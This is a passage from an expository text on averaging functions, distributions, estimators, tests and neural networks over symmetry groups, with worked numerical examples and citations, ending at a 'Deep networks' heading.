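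Finitely many invariant polynomials are enough to separate all orbits. This follows from a theorem that David Hilbert proved in 1890, which *Five Lectures on Projective Invariants* (2013) presents. Consider all sums a₁q₁ + … + a_kq_k in which the q_i are homogeneous invariant polynomials of positive degree and the a_i are any polynomials. Hilbert's basis theorem provides finitely many such invariants f₁, …, f_r from which one can form all these sums. Now let q be any homogeneous invariant of positive degree and write q = Σ a_i f_i, with each a_i homogeneous. Applying S and moving the invariant factors out of the average gives

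q = Σ S(a_i) f_i.

Each S(a_i) is an invariant polynomial of lower degree than q. Repeating the argument for each S(a_i) eventually expresses q as a polynomial in f₁, …, f_r alone. If every f_i had the same value on two distinct orbits, then so would every invariant polynomial, which the separation theorem rules out. *Quantifier Elimination and Invariant Theory* (2026) states this conclusion for all compact Lie groups, which include the rotation groups.

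For cyclic shifts of three numbers, four polynomials suffice: x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁, x₁x₂x₃ and x₁x₂² + x₂x₃² + x₃x₁². The first three determine the numbers up to order, and the last determines which of the two cyclic orders they are in. Larger problems need more polynomials. Haddadin counts 11 generators for the momenta of four particles under the complex Lorentz group, and 33 if three of the particles are identical.

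Invariants that separate orbits can still be numerically unstable. The coefficients of a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 are, up to sign, permutation invariants of its roots, and they determine the roots up to order. But *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (2023) gives an example in which changing one coefficient by a computer's rounding error produces sizable errors in several roots.

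The separation theorem can fail when the group is not compact. Let the nonzero numbers c act on the plane by x → cx. An invariant polynomial q satisfies q(cx) = q(x), and letting c tend to 0 gives q(x) = q(0), so q is constant. *Polynomial Bounds for Invariant Functions Separating Orbits* (2010) uses this example to show that invariant polynomials may be unable to distinguish orbits, here the different lines through the origin. The term "separating" can hide this problem. *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* notes that in invariant theory, polynomials count as "separating" if they distinguish as many orbits as all invariant polynomials together, even if some orbits remain indistinguishable.

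### Counting invariants with the average trace

For a group acting linearly, one can calculate how many independent invariants there are without finding any of them. Let the matrix φ(g) describe the action of g on a vector space V of finite dimension, and average the matrices entry by entry:

P = ∫ φ(g) dλ(g).

Left invariance gives φ(h)P = ∫ φ(hg) dλ(g) = P, so Pv is an invariant vector for every v. If v is already invariant, then Pv = v. Thus P is a projection onto the space of invariant vectors. In a suitable basis, a projection is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each dimension of its image and zeros elsewhere, so its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the dimension of the image. Therefore

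dimension of the invariant subspace = ∫ tr φ(g) dλ(g).

If the φ(g) are orthogonal matrices, P is also symmetric, because transposing φ(g) gives φ(g⁻¹). *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (2026) proves this for finite groups acting on tensors and concludes that a tensor's group average is the invariant tensor nearest to it.

In the group of cyclic shifts of n coordinates, the identity has trace n. Every other shift moves all the coordinates, so its matrix has only zeros on the diagonal and its trace is 0. The average trace over the n shifts is therefore n/n = 1, which matches the dimension of the space of invariant vectors, the multiples of (1, …, 1).

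For the group S_n of all permutations, the trace of each matrix is the number of coordinates the permutation leaves in place. A random permutation leaves any given coordinate in place with probability 1/n, so the average trace is n · (1/n) = 1. The two groups therefore have the same invariant linear functions, the multiples of x₁ + … + xₙ, although S_n is much larger.

They differ only for polynomials of higher degree. A permutation of the variables also permutes the monomials of each degree, so its trace is the number of monomials it leaves unchanged. With three variables, the counts are as follows.

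| Degree | Monomials | Unchanged by a nontrivial shift | Unchanged by a swap | Dimension for cyclic shifts | Dimension for all permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3/3 = 1 | (3 + 3·1)/6 = 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6/3 = 2 | (6 + 3·2)/6 = 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 2 | (10 + 2·1)/3 = 4 | (10 + 2·1 + 3·2)/6 = 3 |

This explains the earlier results for (3,1,2) and (2,1,3). Every polynomial of degree at most 2 that is invariant under cyclic shifts is also invariant under all permutations, so it takes the same value on both orbits. Averaging x₁ − x₂ or its square therefore could not have separated them. Degree 3 has one additional invariant, which makes separation possible.

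*Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models* (Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2021) considers inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere and groups of orthogonal matrices. In that setting, averaging f and then taking its best approximation by polynomials of degree at most ℓ gives the same result as approximating f first and then averaging.

### Averaging equivariant functions

If the output should transform along with the input, as a predicted force should rotate with a molecule, the plain average is the wrong operation. One has to undo the transformation of each output before averaging:

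(Qf)(x) = ∫ ψ(g)⁻¹ f(gx) dλ(g),

where ψ(g) is the matrix by which g acts on outputs. To check equivariance, replace g with gh⁻¹ in the integral for (Qf)(hx), which right invariance allows. Since ψ(gh⁻¹)⁻¹ = ψ(h)ψ(g)⁻¹, this gives

(Qf)(hx) = ∫ ψ(gh⁻¹)⁻¹ f(gx) dλ(g) = ψ(h)(Qf)(x).

For example, let the cyclic shifts act on both inputs and outputs, and let f(x) = (x₁, 0, 0). Then Qf(x) = x/3, whereas averaging without shifting the outputs back gives ((x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, 0, 0). At x = (3, 1, 2), the two averages are (1, 1/3, 2/3) and (2, 0, 0).

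Zhou and colleagues reduce equivariance to invariance under a different action, in which g sends f to the function x ↦ ψ(g)⁻¹f(gx). A function is equivariant exactly when this action leaves it unchanged, and Q averages a function over this action. The proofs for S then carry over to Q. Self-adjointness requires ψ to preserve the inner product on the outputs, and Elesedy and Zaidi obtain such an inner product by averaging any given one over the group. With this inner product and an invariant μ, Qf is the equivariant function closest to f.

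The closest equivariant function can still be much simpler than f. For example, ReLU is not equivariant under the half turn x → −x of the plane. Its equivariant average is (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))/2 = x/2, because max(0,t) − max(0,−t) = t in each coordinate. This average is linear, so it would be useless as an activation function.

The trace formula also counts equivariant linear maps. If φ and ψ are orthogonal, Elesedy and Zaidi give the dimension of this space as

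∫ tr φ(g) tr ψ(g) dλ(g).

For cyclic shifts of n coordinates on both sides, the result is n²/n = n. For permutations with n ≥ 2, it is the average of the squared number of coordinates left in place. This square counts the ordered pairs (i,j) in which both i and j stay in place. Each of the n pairs with i = j does so with probability 1/n, and each of the n(n−1) other pairs with probability 1/(n(n−1)). The average is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of weights, θ₀ and θ₁, in a permutation-equivariant layer.

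### Averaging probability distributions

The matching operator on distributions, S*, applies a random group element to a random input. If X has distribution P and g is an independent draw from Haar measure, then S*P is the distribution of gX. For example, if P always gives (3,1,2), then for cyclic shifts S*P is uniform on the three points of its orbit. Taking expectations over g first gives

E_{S*P}[f] = E_P[Sf],

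so averaging the distribution and averaging the function have the same effect on expected values.

Birrell and colleagues prove that S*P is always invariant, that S*P = P exactly when P is invariant, and that S* is a projection. S*P is invariant because Sf_h = Sf, so f_h and f have the same expected value under S*P, E_P[Sf_h] = E_P[Sf]. If P has a density p with respect to an invariant distribution μ, then S*P has the density Sp, because S is self-adjoint.

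An invariant function has the same expected value under P and S*P, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two distributions. This causes a problem for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. If the real data appear in all orientations and the discriminator is invariant, it may be unable to distinguish them from the output of a generator that produces each object in only one orientation, because that output needs to match the data only after symmetrization. To prevent this, Birrell and colleagues use an equivariant generator and give it random inputs with an invariant distribution, which guarantees that its outputs also have an invariant distribution.

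### Where the name "Reynolds operator" comes from

Osborne Reynolds, after whom the Reynolds number is also named, studied turbulent flow in 1895 by splitting it into an average flow and fluctuations. The equations of motion contain products of velocities, and the average of a product is not the product of the averages. In the notation of this section,

S(fh) = Sf·Sh + S(f⊥h⊥).

Averaging the product fh = (Sf + f⊥)(Sh + h⊥) over the group gives S(fh) = Sf·Sh + S(f⊥h⊥). The mixed terms vanish because Sf is invariant and Sh⊥ = 0, so S(Sf·h⊥) = Sf·Sh⊥ = 0, and likewise with f and h swapped. In turbulence, the term S(f⊥h⊥) describes the effect of the fluctuations on the average flow. If h = f and the input distribution μ is invariant, taking the mean over inputs gives the Pythagorean identity E[f²] = E[(Sf)²] + E[(f⊥)²].

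Joseph Kampé de Fériet named the operator after Reynolds in the 1930s. In fluid dynamics, the group usually consists of translations in time and is not compact. In invariant theory, the name refers to an operator that can be described without an integral, as a linear map R on functions with Rf = f for every invariant f and Rf_h = Rf for every h in the group. For a finite group, R must be S. Since Sf is invariant, R(Sf) = Sf. Since Sf is also the mean of the functions f_g, linearity gives R(Sf) = Rf, so Rf = Sf.

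The algebraic description still makes sense for some groups that have no Haar probability measure. For scalings acting on finite sums Σ c_a xᵃ, R keeps the constant term c₀, and Weyl's unitary trick gives the same result. *Splitting the difference* (2024) notes that the term "Reynolds operator" was strictly defined for linear algebraic groups, which are groups of matrices given by polynomial equations, but also uses it for compact groups.

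In machine learning, Elesedy and Zaidi use the terms "orbit averaging" and "feature averaging", while Mei and colleagues use the term "symmetrization operator", written S. Zhou and colleagues mention twirling, a related construction in quantum machine learning that averages the building blocks of a quantum circuit to make the circuit equivariant.

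## How do statisticians use averages over a group?

Suppose that the input distribution μ is invariant and X is drawn from it. Then (Sf)(X) is the expected value of f(X) given the orbit of X. For the sign flip, for example, knowing the orbit of X means knowing |X|. If |X| = 2, then X is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so the expected value of f(X) is (f(2) + f(−2))/2, the average of f over the orbit.

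Statisticians average an estimator over the orbit of the data to make it more accurate. They also test hypotheses by comparing a statistic's observed value with its values at the other points of the orbit.

### The average as a conditional expectation

A single orbit often has probability zero, as a circle does under the normal distribution on the plane, so conditioning on an orbit needs a definition. The conditional expectation of f(X) given the orbit is the invariant function F with

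E[h(X)F(X)] = E[h(X)f(X)]

for every bounded invariant function h. If h is 1 on some set of whole orbits and 0 elsewhere, this means that F and f have the same average over that set. The function Sf meets the definition, because it is invariant and the non-invariant part f⊥ = f − Sf is orthogonal to every invariant h. Birrell and colleagues prove this for every bounded measurable f. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, describe an invariant distribution as a draw in two steps. The first step picks a representative Φ of a random orbit, and the second applies an independent, Haar-distributed group element g to it. Once Φ is known, only g is random, and the mean of f(gΦ) over g is (Sf)(Φ).

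### Averaging an estimator keeps its bias and cannot raise its variance

Setting h = 1 shows that Sf(X) and f(X) have the same mean. Subtracting the square of this mean from both sides of the Pythagorean identity gives

Var f(X) = Var (Sf)(X) + E[f⊥(X)²].

At each x, the group average of f⊥² is the variance of f along the orbit of x. Since μ is invariant, this group average has the same mean as f⊥². So the total variance of f is the variance between orbits plus the average variance within them, and averaging f over the group removes the within-orbit variance.

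For example, if (x₁, x₂, x₃) is equally likely to be any of the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3, then f = x₁x₂² has variance 97/3. Averaging f over cyclic shifts gives 25/3 on one orbit and 23/3 on the other. These averages have variance 1/9, so averaging removes 99.7 percent of the variance.

An estimator is a function of the data that serves as a guess at an unknown quantity θ. Its bias is its expected value minus θ, and its mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Let x be an entire dataset, and suppose the group acts on datasets without changing their distribution. Then averaging an estimator over the group leaves its bias unchanged and cannot increase its variance, so it cannot increase the mean squared error. Chen and colleagues also prove this for estimators with several components, where averaging cannot increase the variance of any weighted sum of the components.

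Averaging over a group can greatly reduce an estimator's variance. Chen and colleagues discuss estimating the distribution of a single coordinate when the data are invariant under rotations. Suppose we want the probability that the first coordinate of a random point in the plane exceeds 1. The obvious estimator is the fraction of observed points with x₁ > 1. Averaging over rotations replaces each point's contribution of 0 or 1 with the fraction of its circle around the origin that lies beyond the line x₁ = 1. This fraction is arccos(1/r)/π for a point at distance r > 1 from the origin and 0 for a closer point. For the standard normal distribution, the variance per observation falls from 0.133 to about 0.021, so 100 points give the same accuracy as more than 600 points with the obvious estimator.

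By Jensen's inequality, averaging also cannot increase the expected value of any other convex loss. It can increase the expected value of a non-convex loss. For example, suppose that θ = 0, that X is symmetric about 0 and that an estimator returns 0 for X > 0 and 2 for X < 0. Averaging over the sign flip gives an estimator that always returns 1, which lowers the mean squared error from 2 to 1 but raises the probability of a wrong estimate from 1/2 to 1.

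Chen and colleagues note that the variance inequality holds for any random transformations that preserve the distribution of the data, including ones without an inverse, so the transformations need not form a group. Without a group, however, there may be no orbits, and the average can no longer be interpreted as a conditional expectation.

### Sufficiency and the Rao–Blackwell theorem

A statistic T is a function of the data. It is sufficient for a family of distributions if the conditional distribution of the data given T is the same for every member of the family. Once we know T, the rest of the data can't help us decide which member produced the data. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, replacing an estimator with its conditional expectation given a sufficient statistic preserves the bias and cannot increase the variance. The statistic must be sufficient because otherwise the conditional expectation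 could depend on the unknown distribution, and we could not compute it.

The orbit is a sufficient statistic for the family of all invariant distributions. Given the orbit, the data are distributed as gx, where x is any point of the orbit and g follows Haar measure, whichever invariant distribution produced them. Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, state the result for any maximal invariant and note that it holds even when some transformations leave x in place. Averaging over the group is therefore the Rao–Blackwell construction with the orbit as the sufficient statistic.

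The orbit is not sufficient for families that contain distributions that are not invariant under the group. If X is normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, then given |X| = 2, the value 2 is e^{4θ} times as likely as −2, so the sign carries information about θ. Averaging the estimator X over the sign flip always gives 0, which is correct only if θ = 0.

In simple problems, statisticians can work with the orbit directly, for instance by sorting the data. Chen and colleagues point out that this is impractical for images under combined shifts, rotations, rescalings and color changes, because the orbit has no convenient description. Statisticians can still easily apply random transformations and average the results.

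### The sample variance as a group average

If X₁, …, Xₙ are independent draws from one distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the distribution of the dataset is invariant under permutations. Suppose that we want to estimate the variance σ² of a single draw. Since X₁ − X₂ has mean 0 and variance 2σ²,

f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)²/2

is an unbiased estimator, but it ignores all the data after the second observation.

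Let the data be 1, 3, 8. In this order f gives 2. Each pair of observations comes first in two of the six orderings, once each way round, so the average over all orderings is the average over the three pairs:

- 1 and 3 give 4/2 = 2.
- 1 and 8 give 49/2 = 24.5.
- 3 and 8 give 25/2 = 12.5.

The sum is 39 and the average is 13, which is the sample variance. The mean of the data is 4, the squared deviations are 9, 1 and 16, and 26/(3 − 1) = 13. The average equals the sample variance for any n, because the squared differences over all pairs add up to n times the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The divisor n − 1 comes from averaging an unbiased estimator based on two observations.

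For normal data, f has variance 2σ⁴ and the sample variance has variance 2σ⁴/(n − 1), so averaging halves the variance when n = 3 and divides it by 99 when n = 100. More generally, a U-statistic is the average of an estimator that uses r observations, taken over all choices of r from the n available. Chen and colleagues present U-statistics as a classical case of their result.

### Permutation and randomization tests

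A hypothesis test asks whether the data would be surprising under a null hypothesis. Suppose that under the null hypothesis the distribution of the data is invariant under a finite group G. Choose a statistic T that tends to be large when the hypothesis is false, and compute it at every transformed version of the data. The p-value is the fraction that are at least as large as the observed value:

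p(x) = #{g in G : T(gx) ≥ T(x)} / |G|.

The test rejects the null hypothesis at level α if p(x) ≤ α. It is valid if the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis is at most α.

1. Under the null hypothesis, X has the same distribution as hX, where h is an independent, uniformly random element of G. So it is enough to show that, for every fixed x, p(hx) ≤ α with probability at most α over the choice of h.
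2. As g runs through the group, so does gh. Hence p(hx) is the fraction of the numbers T(gx), with g in G, that are at least T(hx). The list of numbers is the same for every h, and only the position of T(hx) in it changes.
3. Among the h with p(hx) ≤ α, take one for which T(hx) is smallest. At most α|G| entries of the list are at least this large, and they include the entries for all the other h with p(hx) ≤ α. So there are at most α|G| such h, and a random h is one of them with probability at most α.

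*Multiple testing* (2026) emphasizes that the second step needs a group. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent draws from a continuous distribution, T(x) = x₁, and the test uses only the orderings (x₁,x₂,x₃), (x₂,x₁,x₃) and (x₂,x₃,x₁). These do not form a group, since repeating the last rearrangement gives (x₃,x₁,x₂), which is not among them. The three values of T are x₁, x₂ and x₂, so p = 1/3 whenever x₁ > x₂. That happens half the time, but a valid p-value would be 1/3 or less at most a third of the time.

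A comparison of two samples might have the values 7, 9 and 12 with a treatment and 3, 4 and 6 without it. If the treatment has no effect, all 720 orderings of the six numbers are equally likely. The sum of the treated values depends only on how the numbers are divided into the two groups. Each division arises from 3! × 3! = 36 orderings, so there are 720/36 = 20 equally likely divisions. The observed sum, 28, is the largest possible, so p = 1/20. Swapping the 6 and the 7 would make the sum 27, the second largest, and p would be 2/20.

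With three observations per group, there are 20 ways to divide the data into two groups, so a one-sided p-value cannot be below 1/20. A two-sided test uses the absolute difference of the means, which stays the same when the two groups are exchanged, so its p-value is at least 2/20. It therefore never rejects at the 5 percent level. With five observations per group, there are 252 divisions, and the smallest one-sided p-value is about 0.004.

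If the group is large or infinite, one draws B elements g₁, …, g_B from Haar measure and uses

p_B = (1 + #{b : T(g_b x) ≥ T(x)}) / (B + 1).

Under the null hypothesis, the original data and the B transformed copies are, given the orbit, independent draws from the same distribution on that orbit. If there are no ties, the observed statistic is therefore equally likely to have any of the B + 1 ranks. With B = 99, a test at level 0.05 wrongly rejects with probability exactly 5/100. Leaving out the added 1s would give a p-value of 0 in one percent of such tests when the null hypothesis is true. Chiu and colleagues prove that the result holds given the orbit for every compact group, whereas an earlier proof covered only countable orbits.

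In 1710 John Arbuthnott observed that more boys than girls had been christened in London in each of 82 years. If boys and girls were equally likely to lead in any year, the probability of this would be 1/2⁸². *Multivariate Symmetry* (2023) describes Arbuthnott's analysis as perhaps the first published nonparametric test, and in effect a test of symmetry under a change of sign. R. A. Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman developed permutation tests in the 1930s, and Wassily Hoeffding extended them to other groups in 1952.

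The choice of group determines the null hypothesis. *Random Invariance Testing on Quadratic Form Statistics with Application to Autocorrelation* (2026) explains that, for data with finite variances, invariance under permutations implies equal variances but allows correlation. Invariance under independent sign flips of the coordinates rules out correlation but allows unequal variances, and invariance under rotations implies both equal variances and zero correlation. A test may therefore reject for a reason other than the one the researcher had in mind. For example, if a treatment changes only the spread of the outcomes, the permutation test's null hypothesis is false even though the means are equal. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics with Applications to Bootstrap* (2026) notes that the small-sample guarantee disappears when the data are not invariant under the null hypothesis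 of interest. Joseph Romano proved in 1990 that for some problems, such as testing a mean or a median with sign flips, the test still has the right level in large samples.

### The Hunt–Stein theorem

In a permutation test, the group leaves the null distribution unchanged, but in other problems a group can turn one candidate distribution into another. Suppose X is normal in the plane with unknown mean θ and independent coordinates of variance 1, and we want to test θ = 0 against |θ| = 1. Rotating the data rotates θ, which leaves the null hypothesis unchanged and maps alternatives to alternatives. Such a testing problem is called invariant, and it seems natural to use a test that depends only on |X|. The Hunt–Stein theorem gives conditions under which some invariant test does as well in the worst case as any other test.

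Let φ(x) be the probability with which a test rejects after observing x. The power of a test at an alternative is its probability of rejecting there, and a maximin test has the largest possible minimum power among tests of level α. The modern version in *Global optimality under amenable symmetry constraints* (2024) assumes that the group is amenable, a condition weaker than compactness, and that the distributions have densities with respect to a common invariant measure. Then for every test φ there is an almost invariant test φ̄ such that, for every distribution P of X in the problem,

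inf_g E[φ(gX)] ≤ E[φ̄(X)] ≤ sup_g E[φ(gX)].

"Almost invariant" means that for each g, φ̄(gx) = φ̄(x) except on a set of x of measure zero. If φ has level α, the upper bound implies that φ̄ does too, because gX has a null distribution whenever X does. The lower bound implies that the minimum power of φ̄ is at least that of φ. So if a maximin test exists, an almost invariant maximin test exists too.

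For a compact group, the proof only has to apply the symmetrization operator once. Let φ̄ = Sφ. Then φ̄ is invariant and lies between 0 and 1. Its expectation E[φ̄(X)] is the average of E[φ(gX)] over the group, so it lies between the smallest and largest of these values.

In the normal mean example, the test that rejects when x₁ > 1.645 has level 0.05. Its power is 0.26 at θ = (1,0) but only 0.004 at θ = (−1,0). Averaging this test over rotations gives a test with power 0.09 at every mean at distance 1 from the origin. The best invariant test rejects when |X|² > 5.99 and has power 0.13 at all these means. By the theorem, no test of level 0.05 has a higher minimum power over them.

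A non-compact group has no Haar probability measure, but an amenable group has a sequence of probability distributions λ₁, λ₂, … that become invariant in the limit, meaning that λₙ(Bg) − λₙ(B) tends to 0 for every set B and element g. For translations of the line, an example is the sequence of uniform distributions on [−n, n]. Statisticians average the test φ over each λₙ. The averaged tests take values between 0 and 1, so some subsequence converges in a suitable weak sense, and statisticians use its limit.

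*E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) cites Lehmann and Romano's textbook for the theorem and lists finite, compact, commutative and solvable groups as amenable. The free group on two generators is not amenable.

The condition can't be dropped. Suppose X and Y are independent normal vectors in the plane with mean 0 and covariance matrices Σ and ΔΣ, where Σ is unknown, and we test Δ = 1 against Δ = 4. Applying any invertible matrix A to both vectors changes Σ but not Δ. These matrices form a group that is not amenable. They can turn any two linearly independent vectors into any other such pair, so an invariant test with level 0.05 must ignore the data and reject with probability 0.05 in all cases. But the distribution of Y₁/X₁ depends only on Δ. Rejecting when |Y₁/X₁| > 12.7 has level 0.05 and power 0.099 for every Σ, almost twice the power of the invariant test.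 This test is still invariant under the lower triangular matrices with positive diagonal, which *A unified minimax result for restricted parameter spaces* (2012) lists among the amenable groups.

The theorem has a counterpart for estimation. If the group is amenable and some estimator has the smallest possible worst-case error, then some equivariant estimator also achieves that error. *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures* (2020) proves a variant of the theorem and pairs it with an equivariant neural network that learns estimation procedures.

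### Testing whether a symmetry holds

All of these gains depend on a symmetry that the data may not have. We can test for this symmetry by taking invariance as the null hypothesis and choosing a statistic that is sensitive to many kinds of asymmetry.

Chiu and Bloem-Reddy test whether the distribution P of the data is invariant by measuring its distance from its group average S*P, which equals P exactly when P is invariant. They measure the similarity of two points with a kernel k(x,y), which is largest when x = y. The distance is the mean similarity of two draws from P, plus that of two draws from S*P, minus twice that of one draw from each. To get a p-value, they apply a separate random group element to each observation and recompute the distance, repeating this 200 times.

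They tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, each with 200 observations, at significance level 0.05. For rotations in four dimensions, the invariant data came from a standard normal distribution, and the asymmetric data came from the same distribution shifted by 0.4 along one axis. For permutations of ten coordinates, the asymmetric data had a random covariance matrix. The table gives the percentage of datasets for which each test rejected invariance.

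| Test | Rotations, invariant data | Rotations, shifted data | Permutations, asymmetric data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance with random group elements | 5.0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Ordinary two-sample kernel test on original and transformed data | 4.1 | 87.0 | 98.7 |
| Faster approximation of the kernel distance | 5.1 | 89.6 | 12.2 |
| Comparison along random directions | 6.8 | 93.5 | 87.2 |

The ordinary two-sample test does not use the fact that the orbit is sufficient, and it detects the shift less often. The approximate kernel test missed most of the asymmetric datasets in the last column, so a failure to reject is weak evidence of symmetry. A kernel can also be hard to choose. Lawrence and colleagues give this as a reason to train a classifier instead, because a kernel for materials would have to include chemical information.

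These tests examine the distribution of the inputs, but a test of the target's symmetry has to examine the distribution of Y given X. To test whether Y rotates with X in the plane, one can rotate each pair (X, Y) until X points in a standard direction. If the conditional distribution is equivariant, the rotated Y is independent of the original direction of X, given |X|. This method also works for non-compact groups. Chiu and colleagues tested Lorentz symmetry on simulated particle jets, using the momenta of the two leading particles in samples of 100 jets. Their randomization tests rejected the symmetry in less than 1 percent of 1,000 repetitions. After they shuffled the second particle between jets, which destroys the symmetry, the tests rejected it in 65 to 78 percent.

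They applied the same approach to a trained network by letting Y be its output. For a digit classifier trained on rotated images, the rejection rate settled near 5 percent, the rate expected of an invariant function, after 30 passes through the training data. But repeating a test during training raises the chance of a false rejection unless the test accounts for the repetition. *Anytime-valid tests of group invariance through conformal prediction* (2025) constructs tests for compact groups that remain valid when checked after every new observation.

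Sometimes the symmetry is only partly known. Cholaquidis, Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues (2026), in *Testing invariance under parameterized group actions*, test for a mirror symmetry whose mirror must be estimated from the data. If an orthogonal matrix g preserves the distribution, it also preserves the covariance matrix Σ, so gΣ = Σg. When the eigenvalues of Σ are distinct, g can only keep or reverse each eigenvector, which leaves 2^d candidates in d dimensions. Estimating the mirror from the same sample changes the distribution of the test statistic, so the test uses a bootstrap to correct for this.

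Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025) show in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance* that finding the single transformation that most changes the distribution can be computationally intractable. They also show that sampling random group elements is enough to estimate, up to a constant factor, how far a distribution is from invariance. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* extends this approach from kernels to a general class of discrepancy measures.

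## What happens when a neural network is averaged over a group?

In the 1960s Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert averaged a simple neural network, the perceptron, over a group in order to prove what it cannot compute. The input of a perceptron is a set X of black points on a finite grid. The perceptron evaluates a fixed family of features φ, each of which gives 1 or 0 depending on X, and answers yes if

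Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ.

Training adjusts only the weights α_φ and the threshold θ. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) describe this as adding up evidence from many small experiments.

### The group invariance theorem

Let a finite group G permute the points of the grid. Suppose that the family of features is closed under G, so that for every feature φ and every g, the function φ_g(X) = φ(gX) is also in the family. If the perceptron's answer is invariant under G, then some choice of weights gives the same answers and assigns equal weights to any two features that the group exchanges. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, prove this by averaging the score s(X) = Σ α_φ φ(X):

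1. Since the answer is invariant, the scores s(gX) for all g in G are either all above θ or all at most θ.
2. Their mean (Ss)(X) therefore lies on the same side of θ as s(X), and a perceptron with the score Ss gives the same answers.
3. Ss is again a weighted sum of features. The new weight of φ is the mean of the old weights of its transformed versions φ_g over all g in G. Any two features that the group exchanges have the same transformed versions, so their new weights are equal.

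Averaging generally changes the score but leaves it on the same side of the threshold. In *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, Bruce and Easdown (1992) state the theorem with the threshold fixed at zero, so they also require the family to contain a constant feature, whose weight can play the role of θ.

### What an invariant perceptron cannot compute

Suppose that each feature is the color of a single point, and that the group is transitive, meaning that it can move any point to any other. All the weights can then be equal, so the perceptron can only compare the number of black points with a threshold. For example, it cannot compute whether two pixels have the same color. Swapping the pixels does not change the answer, so by the theorem the answer would have to depend on γ(x₁ + x₂) for a single weight γ. This score would have to exceed θ for zero and two black pixels but not for one, which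 is impossible for a linear function.

Features that depend on two pixels help only to some extent. Under shifts, all pairs with the same displacement share a weight, so the score depends only on the number of black pairs at each displacement. On a ring of six pixels numbered 0 to 5, the figures {0,1,3} and {0,2,3} both have one pair at each of the distances 1, 2 and 3. No shift-invariant perceptron with such features can distinguish them, although neither is a shift of the other. Their gaps around the ring are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, the two cyclic orders from the earlier example. A three-pixel feature can distinguish them, because the pattern {i, i+1, i+3} occurs once in {0,1,3} and never in {0,2,3}.

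Some functions require a feature that depends on every point. One example is deciding whether the number of black points is odd. Suppose a perceptron does this with features that each report whether all the points of some set A are black. After averaging over all permutations of the n points, features whose sets have the same size share a weight. A figure with k black points contains k(k−1)…(k−j+1)/j! sets of j black points, which is a polynomial of degree j in k. If the largest set A has K points, the averaged score is a polynomial of degree at most K in k. The score must cross the threshold θ n times as k goes from 0 to n, because each added black point changes the answer. This requires a polynomial of degree at least n, so K = n.

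Even with all these features, the weights become very large. Minsky and Papert show that if the score must be above 2 for odd numbers and below 0 for even ones, the averaged weight for sets of size j exceeds 2^j in absolute value, which is more than a million for sets of 20 points.

Bruce and Easdown use the theorem to repair a proof from *Perceptrons*. The proof concerns a set of points split into two halves of 2n points each. A perceptron can decide whether more than n points in a given half are black using features that each depend on a single point. But to decide whether this holds for both halves, or for at least one, it needs features that depend on more and more points as n grows. Averaging over permutations within each half turns the perceptron's score into a polynomial in the two counts of black points, and no polynomial of fixed degree has the required signs for every n.

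Shifts form a group on a ring or a torus, so Minsky and Papert let their grid wrap around where necessary. Gordon objects in *Extension of the Group Invariance Theorem for Perceptrons* that real images have edges, so a large enough shift moves a figure off the page. Gordon extends the theorem by replacing groups with groupoids, in which some transformations cannot follow others.

### Linear models and two-layer networks

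For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and a transitive group of permutations, averaging gives

(Sf)(x) = (w₁ + … + wₙ)·x̄ + b,

where x̄ is the mean of the inputs. The average of a linear model over all shifts of a picture thus depends only on the picture's mean brightness.

If the group is not transitive, the average retains one mean for each block of coordinates that the group mixes. *Geometry of Linear Neural Networks* (2023) explains how to find these blocks by splitting the coordinates into the cycles of each generator and merging cycles that overlap. For example, if a group acting on four coordinates is generated by the swap of 1 with 2 and the swap of 2 with 3, the average depends only on (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 and x₄.

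A nonlinear hidden layer preserves much more. Take a two-layer network f(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(⟨wᵢ,x⟩) with N hidden units, where σ is the activation function and ⟨w,x⟩ is the inner product. Averaging it over the d cyclic shifts g₁, …, g_d gives

(Sf)(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_ℓ σ(⟨wᵢ, g_ℓ x⟩).

Mei and colleagues identify this averaged network as a convolutional network with global average pooling. For a fixed i, the numbers ⟨wᵢ, g_ℓ x⟩ are the responses of one filter wᵢ at all d positions, which is what a convolutional layer computes. The network then applies σ to each response, takes the mean over positions (the pooling step) and combines the N means with the weights aᵢ. The averaged network has as many parameters as the original. Filters in practical convolutional networks are much shorter than wᵢ, with only a few nonzero entries.

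The function max(0, x₁ − x₂) is such a network with the single filter (1,−1,0), and its average was 2/3 on the orbits of both (3,1,2) and (2,1,3). Adding a bias of −1 separates the two orbits, because max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) takes the values 1, 0, 0 on the first and 0, 0, 0 on the second, so the averages are 1/3 and 0.

Biases are even more important for rotations. If w and x are vectors in the plane, the average of ReLU(⟨w,x⟩) over all rotations of x is

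(1/2π) ∫ max(0, |w||x| cos θ) dθ = |w||x|/π.

Without biases, the average of any two-layer ReLU network on the plane is therefore a constant times |x|, however many hidden units it has. With a bias b < 0, the averaged unit is zero for |x| ≤ −b/|w| and positive for larger |x|. Combining such units gives many other functions of |x|.

### Deep networks

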